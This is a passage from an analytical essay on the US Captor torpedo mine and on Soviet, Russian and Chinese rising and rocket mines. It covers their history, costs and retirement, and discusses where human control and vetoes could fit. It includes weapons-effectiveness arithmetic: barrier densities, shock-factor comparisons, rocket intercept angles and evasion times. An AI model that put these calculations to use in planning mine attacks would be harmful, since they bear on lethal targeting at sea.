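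The torpedo searches in a circle or in a weaving pattern that the Navy calls a snake. It homes either actively, by sending out pulses and steering toward the echoes, or by combining this with steering toward the target's own noise. Its electronics must now determine which echo or sound to follow. The sources describe a library of signatures in the mine, but none mentions one in the torpedo.

A limit on how shallow the torpedo can search may be the main protection for surface ships at this stage. FAS gives a minimum search depth of 20 yards (18 metres). A torpedo that stayed below that would pass under most ships, though a few fully laden tankers reach deeper. The figure may be wrong, because the same entry gives a maximum setting of 1,500 yards, three times the depth the torpedo reportedly reaches. The entry may use yards where it should use feet, and a minimum of 20 feet would leave most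 large ships exposed. The settings on Captor's version of the torpedo may also have differed.

If the torpedo reaches the submarine, it detonates 98 pounds of explosive. The moored Mk 56 carried 360 pounds, but its charge might go off a hundred feet away. By the shock-factor formula given earlier, 98 pounds at 31 feet produces about the same shock factor as 1,000 pounds at 100 feet, and a homing torpedo is designed to explode at the hull. If the torpedo finds nothing, it runs out of fuel within minutes, and the mine can't attack again because it carries only one torpedo.

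### Whether it could spare friendly submarines

The VP-4 Association says that Captor's detection system sought hostile submarines and ignored "friendly submarine acoustic signatures". A mine could literally do the second of these. People could have decided which submarine types were friendly and which were hostile, and Captor's signature library could have held rules that rejected American types or accepted only Soviet ones.

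This might have worked fairly well during the Cold War. Many Soviet nuclear submarines had two propellers, for example, while nearly all American ones had one, and few other navies operated nuclear submarines. But such rules could have failed for an American submarine with a damaged propeller or one from a class too new to be in the library, and allied submarines would have needed their own recordings.

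Even a perfect list of acoustic signatures would have been no help once the torpedo left the capsule. Active homing follows echoes, and American and Soviet hulls return similar echoes. If an American submarine was trailing a Soviet one closely, as American submarines often did, the mine could have classified the Soviet submarine correctly and still sent its torpedo into the American one.

Another version of the claim is that friendly submarines could prevent an attack by answering the mine with an acoustic signal. The mine would have had to transmit a signal and the submarine to reply, in waters where both depended on silence. None of the more detailed descriptions of the weapon includes such an exchange.

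The Navy's attitude to mines is indirect evidence that Captor could not dependably avoid attacking American submarines. The National Research Council reported a general perception in the Navy that mining's "relatively indiscriminate targeting" restricted American forces as much as an enemy's. That perception concerned mines in general, so it does not show that Captor lacked a feature for sparing friendly submarines, but it makes it unlikely that commanders would have relied on one to send submarines through a live Captor field. The ordinary precaution with Captor, as with any mine, was to tell friendly crews where the field was and keep them out.

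The evidence therefore supports less than is usually claimed. Captor could separate submarines from surface ships, and it may have been able to reject types of submarine that people had listed, but its sensors could not establish nationality.

### Fifty mines or a thousand

Captor was principally a barrier weapon, according to the Naval Submarine League, an American association that promotes submarines. The appeal of a moving warhead shows up most clearly in the number of mines a barrier needs. If each mine reaches a distance $r$ to either side, closing a passage of width $L$ takes

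$$N=\frac{L}{2r}$$

mines in an evenly spaced line. For a passage 100 kilometres wide, mines that reach 1,000 metres to each side give unbroken cover with 50. Fixed charges that are lethal at 50 metres take 1,000. If the published "firing range" of 7,300 metres were the true reach, seven Captors would do.

The comparison favours the fixed charge too much because it ignores depth. A torpedo can climb or dive to its target, but a submarine 60 metres above or below the line of fixed charges would pass unharmed. Covering 300 metres of depth would therefore take at least three lines, or 3,000 mines.

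The figure of 50 also assumes that no mine or torpedo fails. If, to use invented numbers, each mine detected and correctly classified 80 per cent of the submarines that passed within reach, and 70 per cent of its torpedoes then succeeded, a submarine crossing the line would have a 56 per cent chance of being hit. A second line of 50 mines would raise this to 81 per cent, and a third to 91 per cent, if the failures were independent.

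An aircraft dropping mines by parachute also cannot place them exactly two kilometres apart, so the line will have gaps and overlaps. In the extreme case, where 50 mines land at random along the 100 kilometres, they cover only about 63 per cent of it. With the same failure rates as before, the chance of hitting a submarine falls to 43 per cent, and raising it to 90 per cent would take a little over 200 mines in total.

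Each mine can also fire only once. After it fires, it leaves a two-kilometre gap in the evenly spaced line until somebody lays a replacement, and a second submarine on the same track could pass through. An enemy might open such a gap with a decoy that sounds like a submarine. A fixed charge also fires only once, but losing one of a thousand leaves a gap of only 100 metres.

Captor's detection range depends on how much noise the submarine makes. In the simplest model of how sound spreads, cutting a vessel's noise by 6 decibels halves the distance at which a given hydrophone can detect it. A barrier that needed fifty mines would then need a hundred. Quieter submarines could therefore have opened gaps in a Captor barrier.

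GAO, Congress's audit office, concluded in *Issues Identified in 21 Recently Published Major Weapon System Reports* (1980) that the Navy needed more Captors than it planned to buy. The published summary does not give the number needed or the reasoning.

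## Captor's development, production and retirement

In the 1960s, the U.S. Navy's antisubmarine mines all carried fixed charges. SLDinfo's *Closing the US Navy’s Mine Warfare Gap* (2015) lists four types, the Mk 52, 55, 56 and 57, which entered service in the 1950s and 1960s. These mines could damage only submarines that passed close by, and the Soviet Union was building nuclear submarines that could cross an ocean fast, deep and without surfacing. This led to the requirement for Captor. The Mk 46 torpedo of 1965 made Captor practical because the torpedo was slim enough to fit in a capsule that a submarine could launch from a torpedo tube.

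The Mine Division of the Naval Ordnance Laboratory developed Captor, according to the VP-4 Association. In 1972 the Navy awarded a contract to Goodyear Aerospace. Goodyear did not start producing the mines until 1978, so the first years of the contract presumably went into engineering and trials, although some histories call it the production contract.

Captor entered service in 1979. SLDinfo gives the year as 1980 and mistakenly lists the Mk 37 as Captor's torpedo. The Navy used the Mk 37 in a different mine, the Mk 67 of 1983.

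### What the auditors found

Captor's test scores do not appear to be public. The closest substitute is GAO's 1980 review of 21 weapon programmes, which examined reliability, performance limits and vulnerability as well as quantities. GAO found faults in several of the other weapons. For example, the XM-1 tank had not proved durable, and a new warhead for the Maverick missile had fuze trouble. GAO's only published finding about Captor was that the Navy needed more of the mines.

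This is only weak evidence that the mine itself worked well, because GAO's summary gives most programmes only a clause, which leaves little room for a second complaint. Poor reliability can also cause a shortage of mines. If the mines in the invented barrier described earlier worked half as well, the Navy would need about seven lines of them to do nearly as much as three lines of the original mines.

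A year later, GAO's broader report, *An Assessment of the Navy's Mine Warfare Mission* (1981), concluded that the Navy would find it hard to carry out "even the most limited type of mining". GAO expected several new mines, then in development or limited production, to eventually correct many of the weaknesses. Captor was probably one of them, although the report's summary names none. GAO also wanted the Navy to decide whether to give mine warfare a high budget priority.

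### Price and numbers

A Captor cost $113,000 in fiscal 1978 and $377,000 in fiscal 1986. American consumer prices rose by about two-thirds over those years, so the mine's real price roughly doubled. The comparison is uncertain, because some listings also give the lower price for 1986 and it is unclear from the published figures whether both prices include the torpedo. If the rise was real, smaller yearly orders may explain part of it, since the factory's fixed costs would have been spread over fewer mines. A later version of the Mk 46 torpedo may explain some of the rest.

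The Navy planned to buy 5,785 Captors, which would have cost about $650 million at the 1978 price and about $2.2 billion at the 1986 price. The plan's date is uncertain, so 5,785 may be the total that GAO considered too small in 1980 or a later one that the Navy adopted in response.

It is unclear how many Captors Goodyear built. One published count is about 630 mines built, and another is 3,260 procured. Production lasted from 1978 to 1986, which works out to about 70 or 360 mines a year. The difference is too large to be explained by rounding or by a few mines used up in Navy tests.

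The two counts may measure different things. A figure for mines "procured" can include mines that Congress had paid for, or that the Navy still intended to buy, but that the factory hadn't delivered. A figure for mines "built" can be a tally from partway through production that later writers copied as a final total. Either would explain the difference, but no published budget table or delivery record confirms one. A Captor entry on a document-sharing site doesn't count as a separate source from Military Periscope, a commercial weapons database, because its text comes from there.

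The National Research Council wrote in 2001 that the United States had built "a large inventory" of Captors during the Cold War. That fits 3,260 mines better than 630, but a committee worried about shrinking stocks might have used "large" for several hundred expensive mines. The larger figure is slightly more likely to be near the truth, but neither is reliable enough to quote alone.

### The planned barrier in the North Atlantic

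The US Navy planned to use Captors, if deterrence failed, to close the gaps between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, which NATO called the GIUK gap. Soviet submarines based near Murmansk had to pass through them to reach the Atlantic shipping routes.

The gap is about 1,000 kilometres of open water. An underwater ridge runs the whole way across, and its crest is nowhere deeper than about 850 metres (2,800 feet). A mine that could anchor in 3,000 feet of water could therefore be laid anywhere along the crest, but one limited to 1,000 feet could not. This supports the earlier guess that the two published depths for Captor refer to the anchor and the capsule.

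Suppose the Navy had dropped its whole stock along the ridge at random. If $N$ mines lie along a passage of width $L$, each reaches a distance $r$ to either side, and each has a probability $q$ of hitting a submarine within reach, then the chance of hitting a submarine that crosses is about

$$1-e^{-2rqN/L}.$$

The table uses the invented 56 per cent for $q$ and a reach of 1,000 metres. The last column halves the reach, as would happen against submarines 6 decibels quieter.

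| Captors in the barrier | Chance of a hit, 1,000 m reach | Chance of a hit, 500 m reach |
|---|---|---|
| 630 | 51% | 30% |
| 3,260 | 97% | 84% |
| 5,785 | Over 99% | 96% |

A barrier of 3,260 mines would have been effective, at least at first, whereas many submarines would have survived one of 630. The Navy would also have needed mines to replace those that had fired, and others for the passages that Soviet submarines used in the Pacific, so the planned total was less excessive than it looks for a single barrier.

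American planners studied the mine's part in such a war. A document list held by the Nautilus Institute, a research organisation, includes a study of sea control in a NATO scenario set in 1981. One volume covers Captor together with towed sonar arrays, anechoic coatings and torpedo countermeasures. Anechoic coatings on a submarine's hull absorb sonar pulses, which would weaken the echo that Captor's torpedo followed. Their inclusion in the same volume suggests that the planners took defences against Captor seriously, but the planners' conclusions cannot be determined from the title alone.

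### Laying it in time

According to the National Research Council's summary of the generally accepted rules, a country may not lay armed mines in international waters before war breaks out, except in special circumstances. If it does, it must announce where they are and keep forces nearby to warn approaching ships. The Navy intended Captor mainly for allied and international waters, so in most plausible cases it would have had to lay the mines in the last days of a crisis or the first days of a war, when Soviet submarines would also have been leaving port.

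Aircraft were the fastest way to lay the mines. A B-52 bomber can carry about 70,000 pounds, and the 500 mines in a single evenly spaced line would have weighed nearly 1.2 million pounds. The line would have taken at least 17 bomber loads, and probably more, because the 12-foot mines would fill the space on each aircraft before reaching its weight limit. The Air Force still had Captor in its plans in 1989, when crews loaded one onto a B-52 at Loring Air Force Base in Maine. But bombers flying straight lines over the sea would have shown an observer where the minefield lay.

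A submarine could lay the mines unseen, but an attack submarine of the period carried only about two dozen weapons, and each Captor took the place of a torpedo. A line of 500 mines would have taken about 21 full loads. Surface ships could carry more, but they took longer to arrive and would have been working in water that enemy submarines were trying to cross. These two slower methods suited small fields, such as one outside a single port, better than the main barrier.

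Submarines already in the Atlantic when the barrier was laid would have been beyond it, but they would still have had to cross it to return home for more torpedoes.

### The Navy stops buying mines

The Navy answered GAO's question about priorities in its fiscal 1987 budget request, which included no sea mines. According to the Naval Submarine League, the Navy had cut back its plans for Captor and the Mk 67 because other purchases came first. Thomas Hartnett, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, objected, arguing that mines could offset the Soviet advantage in numbers by multiplying the effect of existing U.S. forces.

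Goodyear stopped producing Captors in 1986, five years before the Soviet Union collapsed and when the Soviet submarine fleet was still the largest in the world. The end of the Soviet threat therefore cannot explain why the Navy stopped buying the mines, although it may explain why the Navy later retired them. SLDinfo dates the American neglect of mining to the mid-1980s and calls the field "at best a 'backwater'" in the Navy.

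### A mine nobody could switch off

The Navy also had a project to control mines remotely by sound, which it cancelled in fiscal 1991. Radio hardly penetrates seawater, so a signal to a capsule 300 metres down would have to be acoustic. A ship or submarine would transmit a coded sequence of pulses, and a receiver in the mine would check it against a stored code before carrying out the command.

Few details of the cancelled project are public, but the National Research Council later described what such a link could do. A simple version would turn a mine on or off, or sterilise it. A more ambitious version could use new intelligence to change the target signatures that the mine accepted. The Council suggested an attack submarine as one possible control station.

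Without the link, the crew had to set everything a Captor would do before laying it. If the war ended a week later, the mine would remain dangerous until its time ran out or its battery failed. If an American submarine had to cross the barrier, no one could switch off the mines along its route. The Navy could leave a lane open when it laid the field, but mines dropped by parachute land unpredictably, so the lane would have to be wide, and a Soviet captain might find it.

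Recovering the mines would also have been slow, because a ship would have had to find each capsule in the deep, rough seas between Greenland and Scotland and bring up or destroy its loaded torpedo. According to the Council, the law requires a state to remove armed mines laid in peacetime in international waters, or make them harmless, once the danger has passed. A shut-off signal would have been the easiest way to comply.

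The link might also have helped the Navy lay the barrier in time. According to the Council's summary of the rules, a country may lay controlled mines in international waters in peacetime without announcing them, provided they do not unreasonably interfere with other uses of the sea. A Captor that stayed inert until it received an arming signal could probably have qualified. The Navy could then have laid the field early in a crisis and armed it only if war came.

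Remote control would have had limits. Acoustic signals of this kind carry reliably for only a few kilometres, so after a ceasefire a ship would have had to sail the length of the barrier sending the code. At 20 knots, a 1,000-kilometre barrier would have taken 27 hours. An enemy who learned the code could have switched the barrier off. A signal to the capsule could not have recalled a torpedo already running unless the torpedo also had a receiver.

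In 2001 the Navy's published plan for mine warfare still called for remote control, but the Council found that the plan "differs sharply" from what the Navy was paying for. Ten years after the cancellation, American mines still had no remote-control link.

### Never laid in war

No public source reports that the Navy ever laid Captor in combat. The last significant American mining campaign, against Haiphong and other North Vietnamese harbours in 1972, came seven years before the mine entered service. After that, the only American minelaying in war took place in January 1991, according to Seapower's *Latent Lethality*. Four A-6E attack aircraft, each with 12 Destructors, which are 500-pound bombs fitted with mine fuzes, mined the approaches to the Iraqi port of Umm Qasr. Iraqi forces shot down one aircraft and killed both of its crew. (The CIA had mined Nicaraguan harbours in 1984, with small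 charges that had nothing in common with Captor.)

An attack submarine could have laid a few Captors in secret, but the Navy had little reason to do so. Iraq had no submarines in 1991, and Libya and Yugoslavia had only small submarine forces when American aircraft bombed them in 1986 and 1999. As far as is publicly known, Captor was used only in trials and exercises, so there is no public combat evidence of whether it would have ignored a trawler or a British submarine, or hit a Soviet one.

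### Why the Navy withdrew it

Captor's retirement is usually dated to 2001, though the Navy may have kept a few of the mines after that. The National Research Council called the weapon obsolescent that year and reported that the Navy was withdrawing most of its Captors but keeping a small number for an indeterminate period. The Council described Captor only as an air-dropped mine and listed the Mk 67 as the only mine still laid by submarine, which suggests that the Navy had already stopped laying Captor from submarines.

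According to the Council, the Navy lost interest in medium- and deep-water mines after the Soviet Union collapsed because it thought of them mainly as antisubmarine weapons, and fewer hostile submarines were operating in the deep ocean. This is the best-documented explanation for Captor's withdrawal.

The Council also describes a broader neglect of mine development. The government funded about 240 person-years of this work in 1987 and 36 in 2000, and the Navy planned to cut the figure to zero in 2002. One reason was that mining had no strong sponsor. The official responsible for it was more concerned with clearing enemy mines, and the aircraft best able to lay large fields belonged to the Air Force. Naval officers also tended to judge weapons by the ships they sank, although a minefield can succeed without sinking any. Some believed that the law would sharply restrict the use of mines. The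 Council considered this mistaken and cited the Captor stockpile in response.

The cost of upkeep is a partly documented reason for Captor's retirement. The Council found that there was too little money to maintain existing mines and that almost all of what remained went to the Quickstrike family. It did not say that maintenance costs were why Captor was retired, but that is a reasonable inference, because a Quickstrike is mostly a bomb with a kit attached, while a Captor contained a sonar and a complete torpedo, with an engine and liquid fuel. All of these parts had to work after years in storage and possibly months underwater.

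The torpedo's age is a weaker explanation for Captor's retirement. The Navy was already developing a replacement for the Mk 46 by 1981, when GAO's *The Navy's Advanced Lightweight Torpedo* urged the Pentagon to reconsider cuts to the replacement's reliability and testing work. But Navy ships and aircraft still used the Mk 46 in 2001, so its age alone is unlikely to have forced Captor out. Captor's detection system may have been the larger problem, since the Navy had designed it for the fast submarines of the 1970s and later ones were quieter, but no published source says that this decided the matter.

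According to the VP-4 Association, the Navy considered modifying Captor for shallower coastal waters as one option for a proposed Littoral Sea Mine. The new mine would have attacked surface ships as well as submarines, in water about 150 to 600 feet deep, but by 2001 the Navy had no money to continue developing it. The capability lapsed until the Navy ordered Hammerhead, which Janes' *General Dynamics Mission Systems to prototype Hammerhead encapsulated mine* describes as the intended replacement.

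## Soviet, Russian and Chinese mines that rise or launch at the target

Russia and China kept building the kind of mine the United States gave up. The Soviet Navy had a rocket-firing mine by 1957, more than twenty years before Captor entered service, and China completed its first in 1989.

*Chinese Mine Warfare* (Erickson, Goldstein and Murray, 2009), compiled for the U.S. Naval War College, gives a detailed public inventory of the Chinese mines. A member of the college's China institute told a congressional commission that the institute had reviewed more than 1,000 Chinese articles and concluded that China held a large stock of old mines and fewer modern ones, some of them optimised to destroy submarines (quoted in Truver, 2012, *Taking Mines Seriously*).

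### Three ways to move the warhead

A deep mine can send its warhead up by buoyancy, fire it on a rocket, or release a homing torpedo. Many writers call all three designs rising mines, although the third is an encapsulated torpedo mine like Captor. According to the FAS training slide *Propelled Warhead*, such mines first detect a vessel with a passive acoustic sensor, then switch to active sonar to fix its position.

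The buoyant design is the simplest. A clamp holds down a warhead that is lighter than water and lets go when a ship approaches. The warhead soon reaches a steady speed of

$$v=\sqrt{\frac{2B}{\rho\,C_d\,A}},$$

where $B$ is the net upward force, $\rho$ the density of seawater, $C_d$ the drag coefficient and $A$ the cross-section. A streamlined body 45 centimetres across, with an assumed drag coefficient of 0.15 and 100 kilograms of spare buoyancy, rises at about 9 metres a second and needs 22 seconds to climb 200 metres. Doubling the speed takes four times the buoyancy, and so a much bulkier mine.

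A ship at 15 knots covers about 170 metres in those 22 seconds. The mine must therefore release the warhead before the ship arrives, using two or more sonar fixes to calculate the ship's speed and course. A 20% error in the speed puts the warhead 34 metres off target. It is unclear which mines in service, if any, worked this way. China's M-5 is a candidate, because Erickson and colleagues list it as a rising mine for depths of 200 metres and mention no rocket.

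A rocket mine needs less prediction of the target's movement. One example is the Soviet mine that Western navies called Cluster Bay. According to Military Periscope's *Cluster Bay barrier mine*, this tethered mine detected a submarine by passive sound, then used an active sensor to establish whether the submarine was inside a vertical attack zone. If it was, the mine cut its tether and a rocket motor drove it upward, probably without guidance.

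In principle, an upward-pointing sonar could locate a surface ship by timing its echoes. From 200 metres down, a pulse returns from the surface after about 0.27 seconds. The bottom of a hull 8 metres below the surface returns an echo about 0.01 seconds sooner. That early echo shows that something is overhead and how deep it reaches, but not what it is.

A rocket that rises vertically lets a mine attack from deep water, but it covers only a narrow width. By the shock-factor formula, the 140-kilogram charge in China's EM-52 rocket mine does as much damage at 17 metres as 1,000 pounds does at 100 feet. An unguided vertical rocket is therefore effective against a ship 20 metres wide only if it comes up within about 27 metres of the ship's centreline. An evenly spaced barrier across 100 kilometres would take about 1,850 such mines, compared with 50 Captors.

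A rocket that can tilt up to 30 degrees from the vertical can reach ships 115 metres to either side from a depth of 200 metres, which reduces the barrier to roughly 435 mines. Chinese writers quoted by Erickson and colleagues describe a "directional" rocket mine of this general kind.

Fuel limits how far a rocket can go. Ignoring the fuel needed to accelerate, the propellant required to overcome drag is about

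$$m\approx\frac{\rho\,C_d\,A\,v\,d}{2\,v_e}$$

for speed $v$, distance $d$ and exhaust speed $v_e$. With the body used above, a speed of 50 metres a second and an exhaust speed of 1,800, a run of 200 metres takes about 70 kilograms of propellant and a run of a kilometre takes 340. The whole EM-52 weighs 629 kilograms. Rockets therefore suit mines that attack what passes nearly overhead, while a torpedo suits a mine meant to reach a submarine a kilometre away. The torpedo steers itself with its own sonar, as Captor's did, and can correct for a poor estimate of the target's position.

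### The Soviet line

Soviet designers turned to underwater rockets because American nuclear submarines could outrun their homing torpedoes. *Противолодочные подводные ракеты* (Гуськов, Минаев and colleagues, 2011), a Russian book on anti-submarine underwater rockets, describes the noise problem they then faced. The Soviet Union's existing unguided underwater rocket, the RAT-52 of 1952, had an extremely noisy exhaust. By the accepted theory, a jet's noise grew with the density of the surrounding fluid multiplied by the speed of sound in it, which implied that a rocket would be about 5,000 times noisier in water than in air. A homing rocket could not have detected its target over its own noise, and the submarine's crew would have known of the attack from the moment of launch.

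In 1958 Alexander Minaev, a physicist on the project, discovered that the hot gas partly screens the noise of its own jet. This became the basis for homing rockets. The book is about rockets in general, but the mines also used unguided rockets first and homing ones in the 1970s.

The dates and depths below come mainly from Gogin's hobbyist table *Russia / USSR* (2009), Military Periscope, and Erickson and colleagues. Where two figures appear, the sources disagree or may refer to different versions of a mine.

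| Mine | Year | Depth | Weapon | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KRM | 1957 | 100 m | Rocket | Surface ships |
| RM-2, RM-2G | 1963, 1965 | 450 m, 900 m | Rocket | Ships and submarines |
| PMR-1 | 1970 | Unclear | Rocket | Submarines |
| PMT-1 | 1972 | Unclear | Torpedo | Submarines |
| PMR-2 | 1973 or 1975 | 400 m | Homing rocket | Submarines |
| PMK-1 | 1983 | 200–400 m | Probably a rocket | Submarines |
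| PMK-2 | Unclear | Up to 1,000 m or 2,000 m | Torpedo | Submarines |

The KRM used active sonar. It sat near the bottom on a short mooring, so a minesweeper's cutting wire, which severs the long cable of an ordinary moored mine, would have passed above it.

Military Periscope's *RM-2 rocket-assisted mine* describes a solid-fuel rocket that detonated on impact or by influence, in an attack lasting only seconds. The entry gives a maximum depth of 450 metres, while Gogin gives 900 metres for the RM-2G. Both figures may be right, because a "G" marked the deep-water version of some earlier Soviet mines. But Gogin also gives the RM-2G's weight as 900 kilograms, so one of the two 900s may have been copied from the other by mistake.

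The PMR-2 was a large step up. According to Military Periscope's *PMR-2 rising mine*, it classifies a target by sound, determines the target's course and depth, and calculates an intercept before it launches a homing rocket. The calculation is short. If the target is a height $h$ above the mine and a horizontal distance $x$ away, and approaches at speed $v$, a rocket of speed $u$ meets it after a time $t$ given by

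$$(ut)^2=h^2+(x-vt)^2 .$$

Suppose the mine is at a depth of 400 metres, and a submarine at a depth of 100 metres is 200 metres away horizontally and approaching at 20 knots. A rocket travelling at 50 metres a second should lean about 24 degrees from the vertical, and it arrives after 6.6 seconds. If the mine's estimate of the submarine's speed is off by a fifth, the aim is off by about 14 metres, which homing can probably correct.

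The Soviet Union also had a torpedo mine well before Captor. Gogin dates the PMT-1 to 1972, seven years earlier.

Military Periscope's *RMK-1 anti-submarine mine* says that the RMK-1 replaced the "RMT-1" in 1983. These are almost certainly the PMK-1 and the PMT-1. Somebody seems to have transliterated the names twice, mistaking the Latin letter P for the Cyrillic letter for R, which looks the same.

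The PMK-1 probably fires a rocket, although reference works often group it with the PMK-2 as a torpedo mine. Chinese analysts give its attack speed as 50 metres a second, about 97 knots, which is much faster than any ordinary torpedo. The PMK-2 carries a version of a Russian torpedo, the MPT-1M, with a warhead equivalent to 110 kilograms of TNT. Erickson and colleagues list a capsule depth of up to 400 metres and an anchor depth of up to 1,000 metres for both mines, but elsewhere they give 2,000 metres for the PMK-2. Military Periscope's *Russian Naval Mine Overview* gives a figure closer to the lower one, at least 915 metres, for Russian deep-water mines that work like Captor.

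Russia has also marketed the MShM ("sea shelf mine"), a rocket mine for the shallower water of the continental shelf. Cluster Bay had the same role but was not necessarily the same weapon. Of the mines in the table, the PMR-1 is a reasonable guess for Cluster Bay, because the PMR-2 has a homing rocket and Cluster Bay probably did not.

### China's rocket mines

China began work on rocket mines in 1981, finished its main tests in 1987 and completed the first model in 1989. The Chinese navy calls the mine the T-1, and its export name is EM-52. Erickson and colleagues report that it is 3.7 metres long and 45 centimetres wide and stays active for a year.

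The EM-52 has three fuzes, for standing watch, attack and detonation. The attack fuze is acoustic, and water pressure triggers the detonation fuze. A depth gauge may therefore detonate the charge once the rocket has climbed to hull level, although the published description does not explain this. Military Periscope's *EM-52 rocket-propelled rising mine* adds that the mine has a programmable processor, so crews can presumably change its firing criteria as they can with other programmable mines.

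The same entry gives a maximum depth of 110 metres but says some sources give 200. Erickson and colleagues also give 200, and mention a project since 1994 to reach 500. Different versions of the mine could explain some of the disagreement.

The EM-55 works similarly but comes in a capsule. Military Periscope's *EM-55 rocket-propelled rising mine* lists one version laid by surface ships and another laid by submarines, both with a 130-kilogram warhead and intended for depths of 50 to 200 metres. The mine can combine magnetic sensing with passive and active sonar.

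The Chinese EM-56 is a self-propelled bottom mine, though it is sometimes listed as a rising mine. Its torpedo body travels up to 13 kilometres along a preset course to its position and sinks. It then behaves like any other bottom mine, according to Military Periscope's *EM-56 self-propelled mine*. Unlike a rising mine, it does not send its warhead to the target.

A more radical Chinese idea is a mine that attacks aircraft. Mine-clearing helicopters fly at only 8 to 25 knots and 80 to 100 metres up, so Chinese writers have proposed a rocket mine that the sound of a helicopter would trigger. They have also described a mine that would launch a missile into the air, where it would hang from a parachute until it selected and locked onto a ship or aircraft in view. An advocate of this second design conceded that it had not reached engineering development.

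### Who has them, and how good the evidence is

Russia offered the RM-2 and the PMK-1 for export in February 1993. China bought both PMK mines, according to Erickson and colleagues, who thought it might be copying them. At about the same time, a researcher at a Chinese weapons institute urged China to acquire an encapsulated torpedo mine like Captor, which suggests China did not yet have a satisfactory one of its own. Marine Technology News, a trade publication, says only that China "may possess" such mines alongside its rocket mines.

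Iran is the most important buyer for current events, but the evidence for its purchase is thin. Erickson and colleagues state that Iran bought an unknown number of EM-52s in 1994. Sutton's *Guide To Iran's Naval Mines* (2026), an independent analyst's survey written during the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, is more cautious. It refers to "persistent reports" of imports and lists the EM-52 under other mines. Sutton calls the Maham-3, a moored influence mine, Iran's main deep-water threat, and thinks that an Iranian self-propelled mine may be the EM-56. No delivery record or recovered EM-52 appears to be public, and the claim of a purchase, repeated for thirty years, may rest on a single report from the 1990s.

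Russia and China almost certainly built rocket mines, since independent reference works, export offers and Chinese technical papers all agree that they did. Dates and depths are less reliable, as the disagreements above show. The reference site NavWeaps covers Russian mines in detail from the Crimean War to 1945, but its compiler writes in *Russian Mines* that he lacks "reliable data for mines produced after 1945".

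Performance claims are the least trustworthy. The published figure for the EM-52 is an 80 per cent probability of hitting ships "in range". No published source gives the types of ship, their speeds or the number of trials, and the seller had every reason to choose favourable ones. The figure also covers only hits, so it doesn't show whether the mine can reject a civilian ship such as a ferry.

Chinese publications are better evidence of what engineers were studying than of what the fleet owned. The papers that Erickson and colleagues cite include work on launch trajectories, attack probability and neural networks for fuzes, any of which could have gone no further than a dissertation. Magazine articles are even weaker evidence. But analysts have also been too sceptical. According to Erickson and colleagues, a major American study of naval warfare in 2002 denied that China had rocket mines,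 about thirteen years after China built one.

At a military parade in Beijing in September 2025, China displayed a "special mission" sea mine that, according to the state newspaper Global Times (2025), "can intelligently identify targets and launch autonomous attacks". This is the newest such claim and one of the vaguest, since it could describe a rocket mine, a torpedo mine or an ordinary programmable bottom mine. "Identify" could mean only that the mine can tell a submarine from a surface ship, which Captor could do in 1979.

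### Four seconds to react

The table shows how far a target moves between release and impact. The speed of 40 metres a second follows from the Chinese claim that the EM-52 reaches the surface from 200 metres in five seconds, and Chinese writers give 80 metres a second for a directional rocket. The other speeds are assumptions.

| Weapon | Distance | Speed | Time | Target | Target moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
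| Buoyant warhead | 200 m | 9 m/s | 22 s | Ship, 15 knots | 170 m |
| Rocket | 200 m | 40 m/s | 5 s | Ship, 15 knots | 39 m |
| Rocket | 200 m | 50 m/s | 4 s | Ship, 15 knots | 31 m |
| Rocket | 200 m | 80 m/s | 2.5 s | Ship, 15 knots | 19 m |
| Torpedo | 1,000 m | 40 knots | 49 s | Submarine, 10 knots | 250 m |

In 80 metres of water, a depth typical of the Strait of Hormuz, a rocket rising at 40 metres a second would reach the surface in two seconds.

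A surface ship cannot dodge a rocket that takes four seconds to arrive. International rules allow a merchant ship's steering gear 28 seconds to swing the rudder from 35 degrees on one side to 30 degrees on the other, so in four seconds the rudder turns about 9 degrees and the ship has hardly begun to respond. Changing speed would not help either. If the rocket is aimed at the middle of a 150-metre ship, the ship must end up 75 metres from its predicted position to escape, which would mean changing its average speed by more than 36 knots. The rocket will miss only if the mine's estimate of the ship's position or course was wrong, or if the weapon fails.

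Chinese analysts similarly argue that the PMK-1 attacks submarines too quickly for countermeasures to work. Researchers at a Chinese university did study how well a target could evade a deep-water rising mine, and they suggested using the target's own noise to aim the mine. Such a mine would not need to ping, so the launch would be the crew's first warning.

A torpedo gives a submarine more time to react. In 49 seconds the crew can release a decoy, speed up and turn. Running directly away at 10 knots extends the chase to 65 seconds and the torpedo's run to about 1,330 metres, both well within what a torpedo like Captor's could manage. Moving the 250 metres shown in the table would be enough to evade an unguided weapon, but a homing torpedo follows, so the submarine's best hope is to deceive the torpedo's sonar.

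The rocket's short flight helps protect bystanders. A ship moves so little in four seconds that the vessel the rocket hits is nearly always the one the sensors measured, whereas a torpedo that searches for a minute might find another. The rocket can therefore follow the mine's choice of target more reliably, even when the mine has misclassified the vessel.

### Where a veto could fit

Stopping a rocket after launch is practically impossible. Suppose the mine sends an acoustic alert to an operator at a distance $x$ when it fires. If the flight lasts $T$ seconds and sound travels at $c$ metres a second, the operator has

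$$T-\frac{2x}{c}$$

seconds to decide, because the alert and the reply each need time to travel. For a four-second flight, that reaches zero at three kilometres. An operator one kilometre away would have 2.7 seconds to understand the alert, judge the target and reply, and the rocket would need a receiver that worked over the noise of its own motor.

If a torpedo is launched 1,000 metres from its target, an operator five kilometres away would have about 42 seconds to decide what to do. That is enough for a simple decision if the torpedo can receive the order, but no published description of these mines mentions that ability.

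More time is available before launch. A 15-knot ship detected 1,000 metres away takes about 130 seconds to arrive over the mine, and exchanging signals over five kilometres takes only seven seconds. An operator with a radar picture or the ship's radio identification could then supply the ship's nationality, which the mine's sensors cannot determine.

The designers would still have to decide what the mine does if no answer arrives. They could make it wait for permission to fire, but then it is useless whenever the link fails or the enemy jams it. A mine that fires unless someone objects still works without the link, but it will also fire when a broken link has blocked an objection. The problem is worst in the deep ocean, where there may be no friendly forces within range of an acoustic link.

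Erickson and colleagues list remote control for several Chinese shallow-water mines, including the EM-53 and EM-57, but for none of the rocket or torpedo mines.

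## Ship counters, sensitivity and arming times: where people decide

Most mines have no link that would let an operator stop an attack, so people control them almost entirely through choices they make before laying. In most navies several groups share those choices. A commander, usually with political approval, decides whether and where to lay mines and how long the water should stay dangerous. Specialist planners work out the depth, spacing and settings, and technicians assemble the mines and enter the settings. The crew that lays the mines determines where each one actually lands.

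Iran's reported mining of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 is a current example of most of these choices, although the public evidence is poor.

### Place, depth and spacing

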